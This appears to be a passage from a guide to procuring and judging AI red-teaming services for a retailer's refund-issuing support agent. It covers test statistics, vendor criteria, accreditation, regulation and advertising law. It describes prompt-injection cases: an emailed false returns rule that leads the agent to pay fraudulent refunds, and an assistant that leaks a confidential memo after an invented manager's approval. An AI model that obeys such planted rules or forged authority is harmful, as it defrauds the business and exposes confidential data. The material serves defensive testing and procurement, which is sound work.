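Test results can include a successful attack and still suggest a low overall success rate. Suppose the retailer runs 520 independent attacks to find out whether the success rate is 1% or 0.5%. It should expect about five successes at 1% and two or three at 0.5%. If exactly one attack works, the lower rate is more likely, but the retailer still has a flaw to fix.

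A failed emulation is weak evidence that an agent is secure. The agent may be secure, but the testers may also have picked the wrong method, run out of time or been unlucky. The rule of three doesn't work for so few campaigns, but the exact formula behind it does. At 95% confidence, one failed campaign gives an upper bound of 95% on the chance that such a campaign succeeds, and five independent failures give 45%. Without a positive control, five failures are therefore compatible with an attack that works almost half the time.

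Retesting a repair is easier, because the testers know what used to work. If an attack succeeded three times in ten before the repair and then failed nine independent tries in a row, that would be good evidence that the repair has helped, since an unchanged system would produce such a run only 4% of the time. It would take about 300 failures in a row to show that the attack now works less than 1% of the time.

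The reason an attack failed is sometimes better evidence than the number of failed attacks. If the model still follows the false returns rule but the repaired refund function rejects the payment, the retailer can read the code and see why the attack failed. If the model just didn't act on the email this time, the retailer has only the statistics.

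## Choosing a provider and checking its work

Before comparing providers, a buyer should write down the claim the test has to support. The retailer may need to reassure a bank, an insurer or its own directors, and each may want to know something different about the support agent. CSET warns that a red team whose tools don't match its client's priorities can leave the client with a false sense of security. A provider can only guess at those priorities unless the client states them.

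### From a claim to a service

| Claim | Service | What the provider has to do |
|---|---|---|
| "The attacks that worked in March no longer work" | Vulnerability scan | Repeat those attacks after every change, with the same judge |
| "Skilled testers looked for exploitable weaknesses in the agent, its tools and its web server, and we fixed what they found" | Penetration test | Cover the whole agreed scope, prove each weakness and retest the repairs |
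| "A refund-fraud ring failed to steal $5,000, or our fraud desk caught it" | Adversary emulation | Go after the money using only the ring's means, while staff work as usual |

None of these services can support a claim like "our agent is secure against prompt injection". The retailer would have to limit the claim to a particular attacker or set of attacks, one version of the agent, and a date.

A simple check is to ask which test result would prove the claim false. If the retailer wants to say that refund thieves can't get money out of the agent, a scan through a chat window with no refund function is the wrong purchase, because no result could contradict the claim.

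Some buyers need more than one service. The retailer's support agent pays out money, changes often and attracts organised thieves, so the retailer has reason to buy a penetration test before launch, an emulation after the first repairs, and a scan after each later change. If the agent only drafted replies for staff to approve, a penetration test and regular scans would probably be enough.

The retailer should ask for different people on the emulation, even if it uses the same firm. Testers who have just spent two weeks reading the system prompt know far more than the ring would, and they can't easily forget it.

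Buyers of "AI red teaming" should ask who will test the ordinary software. The OWASP AI Exchange treats conventional penetration testing and attacks on the AI model as separate strategies, and a provider may offer only one of them.

### OWASP's criteria

OWASP published *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0* on 4 February 2026 to help buyers distinguish serious testing from "jailbreak-only" services. The guide covers both consultancies and automated tools.

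According to Help Net Security, good signs in a provider include reproducible multi-turn attacks, custom tests that turn up new findings, and reports that explain what each failure means for the business. OWASP also expects a person to verify every high-severity finding. Bad signs include stock jailbreaks presented as original work, promises of one-click testing or complete coverage, and tests that check a model's written output but not its actions.

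OWASP sets separate requirements for simple and advanced systems. Some advanced systems use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools.

| | Simple systems, such as chatbots with document retrieval | Advanced systems, such as agents with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks a provider should be able to run | Long manipulative conversations, false personas, attacks on document retrieval, repeated attempts | Misuse of tools, planted memories, attacks passed from one agent to another, tricking a low-privilege agent into using an administrator's tools |
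| What to measure | Jailbreak success, guardrail bypasses, invented answers, severity of data leaks, reliability of retrieval under attack | Tool errors, unsafe tool calls, how much MCP misuse the tests covered, how often one agent corrupts another |

The rate of unsafe tool calls is the most useful of these figures for the retailer, but the provider has to say what it divided by. If the support agent makes 400 tool calls during a test, including 15 refunds, and 12 of those refunds are fraudulent, the rate is 3% of all tool calls or 80% of refunds. OWASP tells buyers to distrust scores when the provider can't explain how it calculated the severity or how someone else could reproduce the result.

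Data handling is another criterion. The provider should be able to say how long it keeps a client's data, who can see it, how it isolates sensitive prompts and replies, and whether outside model companies receive any of the data. Clients with very sensitive systems may want tools that run on their own machines.

### Objections from a testing firm

On 19 February, the German security firm usd published a critique titled *OWASP “Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0”* (2026). It calls the OWASP guide solid overall but lists three limitations. The firm sells penetration tests led by human experts, and its complaints, if accepted, would steer buyers towards that service.

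OWASP's split between simple and advanced systems is too coarse for apparently simple chatbots that handle sensitive data. A chatbot that answers staff questions from salary files calls no tools, but a leak could do more damage than a $180 refund. The complaint that the split also overlooks chatbots that connect to internal software or trigger actions is weaker, since a chatbot that triggers actions already belongs in OWASP's advanced class. A buyer can avoid the problem by using a threat model to choose the tests and treating OWASP's two classes as a reminder of what to include.

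usd also thinks that the guide gives automated tools too much weight, because they can't yet match the creative work of experienced people. This was already doubtful in February. An AI system had outscored nine of ten professionals in the university experiment of 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. People still need to choose the goal and answer for the result, but that is a different argument.

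The strongest complaint about OWASP's guide is that it focuses too narrowly on AI red teaming. AI features sit inside websites, mobile apps and other software, which usd found the guide neglects. The agent that took over McKinsey's AI platform got in through an old database flaw. A provider could meet every demand in the table above and still miss that flaw.

In a separate note on terminology, usd says that people in German-speaking markets commonly regard the services in the guide as penetration tests, not red teaming. European bank supervisors make the same distinction. TIBER-EU is the European Union's framework for threat-led penetration tests. Its buying guide, the European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Guidance for Service Provider Procurement* (2025), tells banks not to confuse red-team tests with penetration tests, which often examine one system in isolation. A provider could therefore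 meet OWASP's criteria for red teaming and still deliver a service that European bank supervisors would not accept as red teaming.

### Warning signs for AI-run tests

XBOW's *10 Red Flags to Investigate When Evaluating AI Pentesting Vendors* (2026), from May, deals with penetration tests carried out by AI agents. XBOW sells such tests. Its ten warning signs are:

1. The vendor calls the product autonomous but won't say where people step in.
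2. It promises zero false positives.
3. It allows trials only in its own environment.
4. It calls the testing continuous but runs it on a weekly or monthly schedule.
5. Its coverage figures are vague or implausibly large.
6. It doesn't prove that its findings are exploitable.
7. It can't explain what happens to client data.
8. It has no clear safeguards for live systems.
9. It uses a single agent.
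10. It has added AI to an older product.

Most of these are fair questions to ask any seller, including XBOW. The ninth and tenth mainly describe competitors. The ninth has some support, because GPT-5 scored higher in the university experiment when it ran inside a team of agents than in Codex. But buyers care about what a product finds, and they can measure that directly. The fourth sign depends on the client, since a retailer that changes its support agent twice a year doesn't need nightly tests.

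OWASP and XBOW both stress reproducible evidence and data handling, and both distrust grand coverage claims. OWASP counts human verification of serious findings as a good sign, while XBOW treats human involvement mainly as something an "autonomous" vendor may be hiding. The retailer benefits from having a person check serious findings, as long as the provider is open about it.

### Questions to ask before signing

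A buyer can turn these lists into a short interview. The best questions call for an example or a demonstration, because almost any provider can answer "yes" to "do you test agents?"

| Question | Encouraging answer | Worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| If you find nothing, what will we be able to claim? | A sentence that gives the attacker, the version and the dates | "That your AI is safe" |
| How will your attacks reach the agent? | By email and through planted documents, as a thief's would | Through a chat window |
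| Who does the work, and what does software do alone? | Named people, and a demonstration from start to finish | "Our experts" or "fully autonomous" |
| What do you do when the first attacks fail? | An example from an earlier job | "We have a bigger prompt library" |
| How do you decide that an attack worked? | Payment records, then a person's check | A score from a language model |
| What have you got wrong? | A measured rate of false findings, and an example | "Nothing" |
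| What keeps your agents within scope? | Network blocks and a stop procedure that they have rehearsed | A sentence in the agents' instructions |
| Who else will receive our data? | Named companies and deletion dates | "We follow industry standards" |

The question about failed attacks matters because a provider can give up too early. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 46 attack scenarios in ten real, open-source agent applications, built to test red-teaming services rather than the agents they attack. In one trial, Promptfoo, the testing tool that OpenAI agreed to buy, posed as an ordinary employee and tried to get a confidential memo from a company's AI assistant. The assistant refused three times, and a provider that stopped there would have reported a clean result. In its fourth message, Promptfoo invented a manager's approval. The assistant believed it and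 published the memo's figures after the fifth message.

GreyZone includes an online shop with an unauthorised-refund scenario, so the retailer could reasonably ask a provider to try it. Zhou and colleagues have published only two trials, both with Promptfoo, so nobody can use their results to rank services yet. Once a public ranking exists, providers will have a reason to tune their products to GreyZone's 46 scenarios.

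XBOW's *How to Run an AI Application Pentesting Vendor RFP* also lists questions for buyers who invite several firms to bid. It suggests asking for three complete findings from real jobs and giving the most weight to proof of exploitability and control of risk. A firm should remove anything that identifies the earlier client from these findings. A firm that shows the retailer details of another company's unfixed flaws may later do the same with the retailer's.

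For live tests of banks, the ECB requires at least five references, insurance against misconduct and negligence, and a team of at least three led by someone with five years' experience. A retailer can ask for less, but insurance is still worth requiring if the testers will touch a live refund system. Talking to the people who will do the work is a better check than looking at their certificates. The ECB warns against relying on certificates alone because some can be earned by passing unsupervised multiple-choice exams.

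### What to put in the contract

Much of ECB's checklist for contracts works outside banking. The retailer's contract could include these terms:

- **Service.** The contract defines the test by what the provider will do, and doesn't rely on the words "red team".
- **People.** The provider names the testers and replaces them only with the retailer's consent.
- **Acceptance.** Both sides agree in advance what a complete report contains and how the retailer will check it.
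- **Audit.** The retailer may have an outsider examine the provider's work, and the contract says who pays.
- **Incidents.** The provider reports any security incident at once, including an agent that leaves the agreed scope.
- **Data.** The contract lists every outside company that may receive the retailer's data and forbids all of them to train models on it.
- **Other people's products.** If the testers find a flaw in widely used software, they report it to the maker as well as to the retailer.
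- **Retest.** The price includes a retest of each repair, with a minimum number of attempts.

Two of these terms conflict over logs. The retailer needs full logs to check the work, but anyone who obtained them could use them to rob it. The provider could hand over the full logs at the end, keep a copy until the retest, then destroy that copy and confirm in writing that it has done so.

If the test is meant to be secret, secrecy has to start before the contract is signed, because security is a small profession and someone at the provider may know someone on the client's fraud desk. The ECB recommends that the provider use a code name for the client while it prepares its quotation.

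The fee shouldn't depend on what the testers find. A bonus for a clean result would reward them for missing flaws, and a bonus for each finding would encourage them to report one flaw as several.

### Evidence for each finding

A finding should contain enough detail for a stranger to check it. For the support agent, a good entry might read like this:

> An email containing a false returns rule caused the agent to send refunds to a customer who hadn't paid for the order. The attack worked in 4 of 10 attempts on version 3.2 between 4 and 6 May. Each success cost $180, confirmed in the payment records. An attacker needs a customer account and a valid order number. J. Moreno checked the result by repeating the attack from the logs. The attack failed in all 20 attempts after the repair.

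To support that entry, the provider should supply the emails, the passages the agent retrieved, and its tool calls and their results, with times and version numbers. OWASP wants logs that allow a deterministic replay of a multi-step attack, which means reconstructing the recorded events exactly. The model may respond differently if it receives the same email again, so the buyer needs both the recording and the number of fresh attempts that worked.

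Zhou and colleagues also judge each attack by the state of the application afterwards, not by the agent's reply. In their shop scenario, an attack counts as successful only if a payment is refunded during a task that didn't authorise a refund.

Even the records can be misleading if the test copy is faulty. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes a medical test environment in which an agent received confirmation that it had written to a record, although no record had changed. The retailer should issue a refund by hand in its test copy and confirm that the payment appears, because a successful attack might otherwise go unrecorded.

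Human verifiers should test a finding as well as read it. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to look for flaws in operating systems, web applications and other software. They found that combining a narrow scope with running each suspected attack significantly reduced the number of false reports. A verifier does the same by repeating the refund attack and checking the account.

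The provider should hand over its failed attempts as well as its successes, so that someone else can check whether they really failed. *AgentRedBench* (2026) kept complete records of 178 attacks on AI agents, which let a second model judge them without rerunning the attacks. The two judges agreed 92% of the time on whether an attack had done any harm. But of the 86 attacks that the first judge had marked as failures, the second marked 11 as partial successes.

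The provider's report should also count attacks that never reached the agent separately from those the agent resisted. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), an experiment with 400 runs, one attacking model seemed less capable than it was because its supplier's servers were overloaded and the researchers' software didn't retry. In a commercial test, the same fault would make the client's system look safer than it is.

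### Checking a provider with planted flaws

Good paperwork shows that the provider's findings are real, but not how many flaws it missed. To estimate that, the retailer can plant some flaws and see how many the provider finds.

The retailer makes a copy of the support agent with invented customers. Planting flaws in the live system would be reckless, because a thief might find them first. An employee who won't deal with the provider adds ten flaws of different kinds to the copy. One might let the refund function accept $201, another might let the agent send a customer's address to anyone with an order number, and a third might hide instructions in an attachment. The employee checks that every flaw works and locks away a dated list of them. The contract should say that the retailer may plant flaws, but not which ones or how many.

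Matching the provider's findings to the list of known flaws takes some care. *From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for judging AI-run penetration tests. Most of the researchers work for Ethiack, a company in the same market. A language model first suggests which findings might match which known flaws. An algorithm then pairs them so that each flaw earns credit only once, however many times the provider reports it. For ten flaws, a person can do this by hand in an hour. A vague finding such as "the agent is vulnerable to prompt injection" should earn credit for one flaw at most.

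Findings that match nothing on the list may be false alarms or real flaws that nobody planted. Conde and colleagues recommend that experts review them and add the real flaws to the list. Those flaws are the most useful findings for the retailer, because its own agent probably has them too.

If the provider finds seven of the ten planted flaws, its estimated detection rate is 70%, but the exact 95% interval runs from about 35% to 93%. A provider with a true rate of 35% would still find seven or more about once in 40 tests, and one with a true rate of 93% would find seven or fewer about as rarely. Larger sets of flaws narrow the interval slowly:

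| Flaws found | 95% interval for the detection rate |
|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 19% to 81% |
| 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% |
| 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% |
| 14 of 20 | 46% to 88% |
| 70 of 100 | 60% to 79% |

The retailer therefore can't safely rank a provider that found seven flaws above one that found five. A strict pass mark would also be unfair. If the contract required a provider to find seven of the ten flaws, one that finds 70% of flaws on average would fail 35% of the time, and one that finds 50% would pass 17% of the time.

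The list of missed flaws is more useful than the score. If the provider missed all three flaws that needed an email, it may not have tested email, and the logs will show whether it did. The contract could require the provider to explain each miss and complete any part of the test that it skipped.

A provider can also do better on planted flaws than it would on real ones. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022) ran eight fuzzers on programs with planted bugs, using more than 80 years of computing time. Fuzzers are programs that feed altered input to software until it crashes. They found all 72 bugs planted in one version of a program that identifies file types, but none of the four known real bugs in it. Across all the programs tested, they found none of the 50 known real bugs.

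The main reason seems to have been the bugs' location. In three programs examined closely, 85% of the planted bugs were at most one step away from code that the fuzzers reached easily. Real bugs tended to lie deeper, partly because earlier testers had already removed the easy ones. Those fuzzers are old and differ greatly from today's AI agents, but the retailer's employee could easily make the same mistake by planting ten flaws that each take one email to find. Some of the flaws should need several steps, such as a false rule that does harm only after the agent files it and retrieves it days later.

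The flaws also need to vary. *AuditBench* (2026) tested methods of finding hidden behaviour trained into 56 AI models. Methods that worked on models trained in one way often failed on models trained in another, and the researchers warned that testing on only one kind of model could create false confidence. If one employee invents all ten flaws, they may reflect that person's idea of what a flaw looks like. The retailer can reduce the problem by copying flaws from its own past incidents and public reports about other companies.

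The retailer should run an AI-run test on the copy several times, because agents vary from run to run and each test may cost only a few hundred dollars. In the 400-run experiment, even the model the researchers judged most reliable fully exploited the same target in only 85% of its runs. Conde and colleagues suggest combining the findings from several runs, because an agent that explores a different route each time may find more in total than one that keeps finding the same flaws.

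Two weeks of human work are too expensive to repeat as a check. The retailer could instead plant three or four flaws in the copy that the testers will examine anyway. An emulation follows few routes, so the useful check is to give the team a copy with one known route that the chosen attacker could use and see whether they can break in.

### Two reports on the support agent

Suppose the retailer asks two firms for "AI red teaming". One runs the scan of 520 stock prompts and gives it a new title. The other carries out the refund-ring emulation. Their reports might compare like this:

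| Line | Relabelled scan | Emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "AI Red Team Assessment" | "Emulation of a refund-fraud ring" |
| Main result | "The agent withstood 520 attacks" | The ring took $2,160 of its $5,000 target |
| Attacker | "Malicious users" | Two part-time fraudsters with $500, two customer accounts and 40 order numbers |
| Target | "Customer support AI" | The live agent, with its version, documents, refund function and fraud desk |
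| Route | A private chat window | Email, and text that the agent later retrieved |
| Method | 520 stock prompts, each sent once | One campaign over 11 days, revised after a refusal |
| Test of success | A language model's score | Money in the ring's account |
| Findings | None | One false rule, which led to 12 refunds |
| Detection | No entry | First payment on day 5, account frozen on day 10, another payment on day 11 |
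| Help from the retailer | No entry | The 40 order numbers |
| Untested parts | "Full coverage of prompt injection" | Insiders, suppliers, telephone calls and the login page |
| Evidence | A spreadsheet of scores | Emails, retrieved passages, tool calls and payment records |
| Next steps | "Continue regular testing" | Five repairs, each with a retest |

The scan found nothing, but the line on route shows that its attacks never came near a refund. A director who reads only the main results will miss this and prefer the scan.

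The scan's provider could fix most of its report in an afternoon without running another test. It could change the title to "Jailbreak scan of the model without its tools", delete the claim of full coverage, name the prompt collection and the judge, and list the email, document search, refunds and fraud desk as untested. The retailer would then have an accurate report of a cheap, narrow test.

The retailer should check the emulation report too. The provider shouldn't present the 12 refunds as 12 flaws. The retailer should compare the timeline with the fraud desk's records, ask whether anyone had warned the analyst who froze the account, and confirm that the agent hasn't changed since the test.

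If the contract specified adversary emulation by email against the live agent, the retailer can refuse to accept the scan. If it only said "AI red teaming", the retailer will probably have to pay.

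## Setting standards for public claims

The retailer's marketing department will want to mention the testing on the website, and "independently red-teamed" is the obvious phrase. The relabelled scan would arguably justify it, because an outside firm attacked the model and NIST's definition of AI red teaming requires little more. The emulation would also justify it, even though the attackers succeeded in taking $2,160.

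The phrase doesn't identify the attacker, the version, the date or the outcome, so it doesn't support the conclusions readers may draw from it. A customer may conclude that the support agent is safe to deal with, an insurer that a claim is less likely, and a regulator that the retailer took reasonable care. "Independently" is also vague. It could mean that the testers work for another company, that they didn't help build the agent, or that nobody with a stake in the result paid them. The last is rarely true, since the company under test usually pays.

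A checkable claim contains details that could turn out to be false, and names someone besides the retailer who can confirm them. "An outside firm tried to steal refunds from version 3.2 in April" is checkable in a way that "red-teamed" isn't. Standards can fix some of these details, but a standard for one part of the process is no guarantee of the rest:

| Standard for | What a reader can infer | What remains unknown |
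|---|---|---|
| The tester | The firm has shown an assessor its skills and procedures | What it did on this job |
| The method | The attack met a minimum length or breadth | Whether the attackers succeeded |
| The report | Readers have the facts they need to judge the test | Whether the test was any good |
| The tested organisation | The company has a process for arranging tests and acting on them | Whether anyone attacked this particular agent |

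Compliance with standards for the tested organisation is the easiest kind to mistake for evidence of testing. Cloud Security Alliance guidance for companies that provide AI applications recommends qualified assessors who are independent of the teams that build and run the system. This is a usable definition of "independent", though an internal audit department could meet it. The guidance recommends adversarial testing only "where applicable", so a company could follow it and still decide that its support agent doesn't need such testing.

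### Accredited testers

CREST, the accreditation body, introduced two AI schemes in 2026, and their names are easy to confuse:

| | AI-Enabled Penetration Testing | Security Testing of AI |
|---|---|---|
| What CREST assesses | Whether a firm uses AI responsibly in its own testing | Whether a firm can test AI systems |
| Launched | July 2026 | August 2026 |
| First accredited firms | Closed Door Security, ImmuniWeb, JUMPSEC, Packetlabs, Pentesys, REDSECLABS, Risk Associates, SECNORA, Solusec, Thoropass | Capture The Bug, Cyberis Reply, CyberLab, Swarmnetics |

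No firm is on both lists. If the retailer hired one of the first ten because it was "CREST-accredited for AI", the accreditation would not be evidence that the firm knew how to attack a support agent.

Simpson (2026), announcing the optional July scheme for CREST, described two additions to its standards, one on how a company governs its use of AI in general and the other on AI in penetration tests. Poireault (2026) reports in *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* that CREST's chief executive, Nick Benson, stressed that the scheme falls under CREST's existing complaints and disciplinary procedures. A client whose data ends up in an outside model without permission could therefore complain to CREST, an option that a voluntary charter does not provide.

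CREST had accredited nobody at the launch, and Benson expected the first firm within a month. He said waiting a few more months would have made the launch less meaningful. Poireault (2026), in *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*, reported the first ten firms on 3 September, just over five weeks later. This speed doesn't necessarily mean the checks were weak, because the new module only adds to CREST's ordinary penetration-testing accreditation, which firms must already hold or be seeking.

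The August scheme is the one the retailer needs. Tarre (2026), in *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*, lists what CREST assesses, including testers' competence, methods and tools, and the evidence behind their conclusions. The scheme covers the whole system, including document retrieval, memory, tools and any other software that the AI's output affects, so a firm that can only send jailbreaks to a chat window shouldn't qualify. Applicants must also hold CREST's ordinary accreditation or apply for it at the same time, which partly addresses the complaint that AI red teamers neglect the surrounding software.

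In November, Salivio (2026) named the first four accredited firms and cautioned that accrediting a provider doesn't make the systems it tests secure (*Capture The Bug wins CREST AI security testing accolade*). An accredited firm can still sell the retailer a 520-prompt scan, and the retailer can mislead the public by mentioning the accreditation but not the scan.

CREST also plans requirements for using AI in threat-led penetration tests. Most providers of those tests already use AI regularly, as Pogorelec reported, so for now clients have to set their own rules in the contract.

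### A legally required depth

Financial regulators in the European Union have gone much further than accreditation. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires certain financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration tests (TLPT). Article 26 of the act, the European Union's *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), normally requires a test at least every three years, on live systems that support critical or important functions. Firms may use their own employees for some tests, but they must use outside testers for every third test, and the most significant banks must always use outside testers.

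The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out which firms the duty covers. By default, these are the largest banks, payment companies that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years, central securities depositories and some other large institutions. Authorities can exempt a firm if its importance and risks don't justify a test, and they can add other firms. The rules don't cover retailers, however large.

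The regulation requires an attack phase of at least 12 weeks with at least three scenarios. No more than one scenario may be based on an imagined future threat instead of current intelligence. The defenders must not know about the test. An ordinary penetration test of a single system would not meet these requirements.

A public authority oversees each test. Depending on the country and the firm, this may be a national authority or, for significant banks, the European Central Bank. It appoints a test manager and at least one alternate, and takes part in every phase. It approves the scope, the threat intelligence report and the attack plan, and it can stop a bank from hiring testers who don't meet the requirements. Testers report at least weekly to the test managers and the bank's control team. This supervision matters more than the 12 weeks. A lazy team could spend that time doing very little,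 but a bank that wanted an easy result would need an official with nothing to gain from it to approve a weak plan.

Afterwards, the authority issues an attestation, a document confirming that the test met the rules. The European Commission's *Details of the attestation of the TLPT* (2025) lists the minimum contents:

- start and end dates
- the functions in scope, and any of those that the testers didn't test
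- other financial firms and technology suppliers that took part
- whether the bank used its own testers
- the length of the attack phase in days
- the documents that the authority examined

The list doesn't include any findings, so a bank whose testers reached every target can receive the same attestation as one that caught its testers in the first week. This makes sense because the attestation is mainly meant to save a bank from repeating the test for another country's regulator, but it would be a poor basis for public claims about the bank's security.

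The stated length of a test can also mislead. In exceptional circumstances, a test that can't otherwise continue may go on with the defenders' cooperation, and that time counts towards the 12 weeks. The attestation doesn't have to mention the cooperation, or any access the bank gave testers who got stuck, so a customer who saw "84 days" could easily assume the attack was secret throughout.

DORA isn't about AI, so a DORA test would include a bank's AI support agent only if the agent supported a function in scope. Even then, the testers might never attack it if they found an easier route. The claim "Our bank passed its DORA test" would be wrong, both because the test has no pass mark and because the testers may not have attacked the agent.

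### Specifications for the strongest attackers

A company that trains advanced AI models may have to worry about foreign intelligence agencies. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) propose specifications for "top-tier" red teaming of such companies. They interviewed more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere about what AI security needs most. The specifications ranked second for cost-effectiveness but didn't make the top ten for importance.

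The proposal would match each test to a level of attacker. Gekker and colleagues use a scale where OC3 means persistent groups outside government, OC4 means leading institutions with strong hacking abilities, and OC5 means the best-resourced states. They think commercial red teams can generally imitate OC3 and some OC4 attackers, often at a high price, but that no commercial service can fully simulate OC5.

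They give no comparison of services to support this, but it is easy to believe. A state can bribe employees, tamper with equipment before delivery and save up unknown software flaws for years. A testing firm can't legally do most of that, and few clients would pay for the rest. To make up for the difference, testers under the proposed specifications would start with advantages such as an insider's password, physical access to a building, or the kind of network access an unknown flaw might provide.

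The specifications would also set out the team's expertise in person-years, its budget and the tactics it may use. Person-years improve on DORA's 12 weeks because they account for the number of people working. Urgent flaws might have to be fixed within two weeks and other serious ones within four, then retested. Gekker and colleagues warn that vague guidance would let organisations underfund a test, forbid realistic attacks and still claim to comply.

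Several people behind the proposal could profit from it. Gekker, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo work for Irregular, which sells red teaming to AI laboratories and governments. Lahav and Nevo co-founded the company and own shares in it. The paper discloses that this recommendation and several others match Irregular's services and could expand its market. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews that produced the rankings. Another contributor, Everett Smith, co-founded a startup that makes monitoring tools for AI agents. RAND, the research institute where several of the others work, gave the paper to reviewers with no financial interest in the recommendations and asked them to look for bias.

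The disclosure is unusually frank. The conflict of interest is a reason to want evidence that expensive specifications work, but not a reason to dismiss the proposal. Gekker and colleagues themselves call for research into whether different assessors reach the same conclusions about an organisation, and whether organisations that score well suffer fewer incidents. Until someone does that research, readers could learn from a "top-tier" label mainly how much effort went into a test.

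The refund ring is far less capable than OC5, so the retailer would waste money on a team that could emulate a foreign intelligence service. But the retailer already follows the same principle when it describes the ring by budget, people and access.

### A model for reports

Standards for reports carry less risk, because they don't tell anyone how to attack. A good example comes from another field, where developers test whether their AI models could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. The reports they publish often leave out how they ran the tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for those reports, drawn up in consultation with 23 experts. It includes a scoring guide for outsiders and a three-page template for developers.

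STREAM covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, and McCaslin and colleagues note that red teaming uses different methods. Most of the questions carry over anyway:

| What STREAM asks a developer to report | What the retailer would report |
|---|---|
| The threat model | The refund ring, its goal and its means |
| Which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out | How large a loss would make the retailer switch off automatic refunds |
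| The exact model version, and which safeguards were on | The version of the whole agent, its tools, its refund limit, and whether the fraud desk was at work |
| How testers drew out the model's abilities | The testers' time, budget, access and help |
| Who or what graded the answers, and how well graders agreed | Who checked the payment records |
| The number of runs and the uncertainty | The number of separate campaigns, and of tries at each attack |
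| How well people do on the same questions | How many planted flaws the same testers found |
| Notable disagreements about the results | Any objection the testers have to the retailer's summary |

The safeguard in the last row of the table takes the least effort. If the testers think the claim "our staff stopped a simulated fraud" is too generous, readers should hear that from the testers themselves.

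Both kinds of test also create an incentive to test half-heartedly. A developer would prefer its model to do badly on questions about weapons, and the retailer would prefer thieves to do badly against its agent. Putting less effort into the test makes these results more likely. This is why STREAM calls for so much detail about effort, and why the retailer's report should include it too.

STREAM calls for a sample question and answer. A red-team report couldn't safely include the equivalent, a working attack email, because thieves could use it. McCaslin and colleagues faced a similar problem with questions about pathogens, and they suggest that the developer leave sensitive details out of the public report, give them to an independent third party, and publish a statement from that party. The retailer could do the same with its insurer or a second testing firm.

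STREAM measures how well a test is reported and deliberately leaves out how good the test is. A bad test could therefore score well if its report described all of the test's weaknesses. That would be a good outcome for the checklist scan relabelled as adversary emulation, because its main fault was how it was described.

### What AI laws require

Most new legal duties fall on the companies that train the largest models. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them using state-of-the-art protocols, and to carry out and document adversarial testing. A "state of the art" standard will keep up with the field better than a fixed number, such as 12 weeks, but it is much harder to check. The accompanying voluntary code of practice asks signatories to use qualified outside evaluators as well as their own, with exceptions, such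 as when they can't find any.

The act also requires systems classed as high-risk, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, to resist attempts to manipulate them. An agent that handles ordinary shop refunds would not normally be in that class. The European Union amended parts of the act in 2026 to make it simpler to apply, so companies should check the current text before relying on an older summary.

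California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models (the most advanced ones) to publish a safety framework. When they release a new model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could comply by saying so. The law also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published safety frameworks.

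Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before those standards exist.

An auditor checks whether a developer followed its safety plan and doesn't test the system by attacking it. The auditor can therefore truthfully confirm that the developer complied even if the plan called for only one afternoon of red teaming. These duties also apply only to the model and its developer, so they don't cover the retailer's support agent.

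### Unsupported claims and the FTC

The retailer has legal duties when it advertises. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims, and it expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. If an advertisement refers to a particular kind of evidence, the company needs to have that kind of evidence.

A federal appeals court applied this rule in 2015 to POM Wonderful, which had advertised that clinical research showed its pomegranate products could treat or prevent heart disease and other conditions. The court upheld the FTC's finding that the advertisements were deceptive because the company's studies weren't good enough to support them. It agreed that such claims needed at least one well-designed randomised trial, but rejected a blanket requirement for two.

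Like "clinically tested", "independently red-teamed" suggests a particular kind of evidence. Medical researchers broadly agree on what makes a good trial, so the FTC could ask them whether the evidence for a clinical claim is sufficient. But if it asked security experts whether running a set of stock prompts counts as red teaming, it would get several answers, and the retailer's lawyers could cite NIST's in its defense. An agreed definition would therefore make the law easier to enforce.

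The FTC has also pursued ControlScan, which sold security seals that online shops displayed to reassure customers. In 2010 the FTC accused it of misleading shoppers about how carefully and how often it checked those shops. Some seals showed the current date although ControlScan didn't check the shops daily, and the FTC said the company had done little or no checking of some shops' security. ControlScan settled, and its founder gave up $102,000 in a separate settlement. The case is a warning to firms that issue "AI red-teamed" badges after a quick scan, although a settlement doesn't bind later courts the way the POM ruling might.

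A literally true claim can be deceptive too, because the FTC considers the overall impression an advertisement gives. "The agent withstood 520 attacks" could be deceptive for this reason.

### Insurers as readers

Insurers have a stronger reason than most readers to care whether a test was good, because they pay for the failures it misses. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, has built its business on this idea. In 2025 it introduced AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that covers security, reliability and several other areas, and includes adversarial testing by third parties. An outside auditor checks whether a company meets the standard, and the company can then seek insurance for its agent.

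AIUC loses money on its policies if certified agents fail, but it gains customers if certification is easy. Insurers of AI agents also have few past claims to show which tests predict losses. And an insurer cares only about the losses it covers. If the retailer's policy paid only for losses above $25,000, a ring that stole $5,000 would cost the insurer nothing, so the insurer would have little reason to ask for the emulation.

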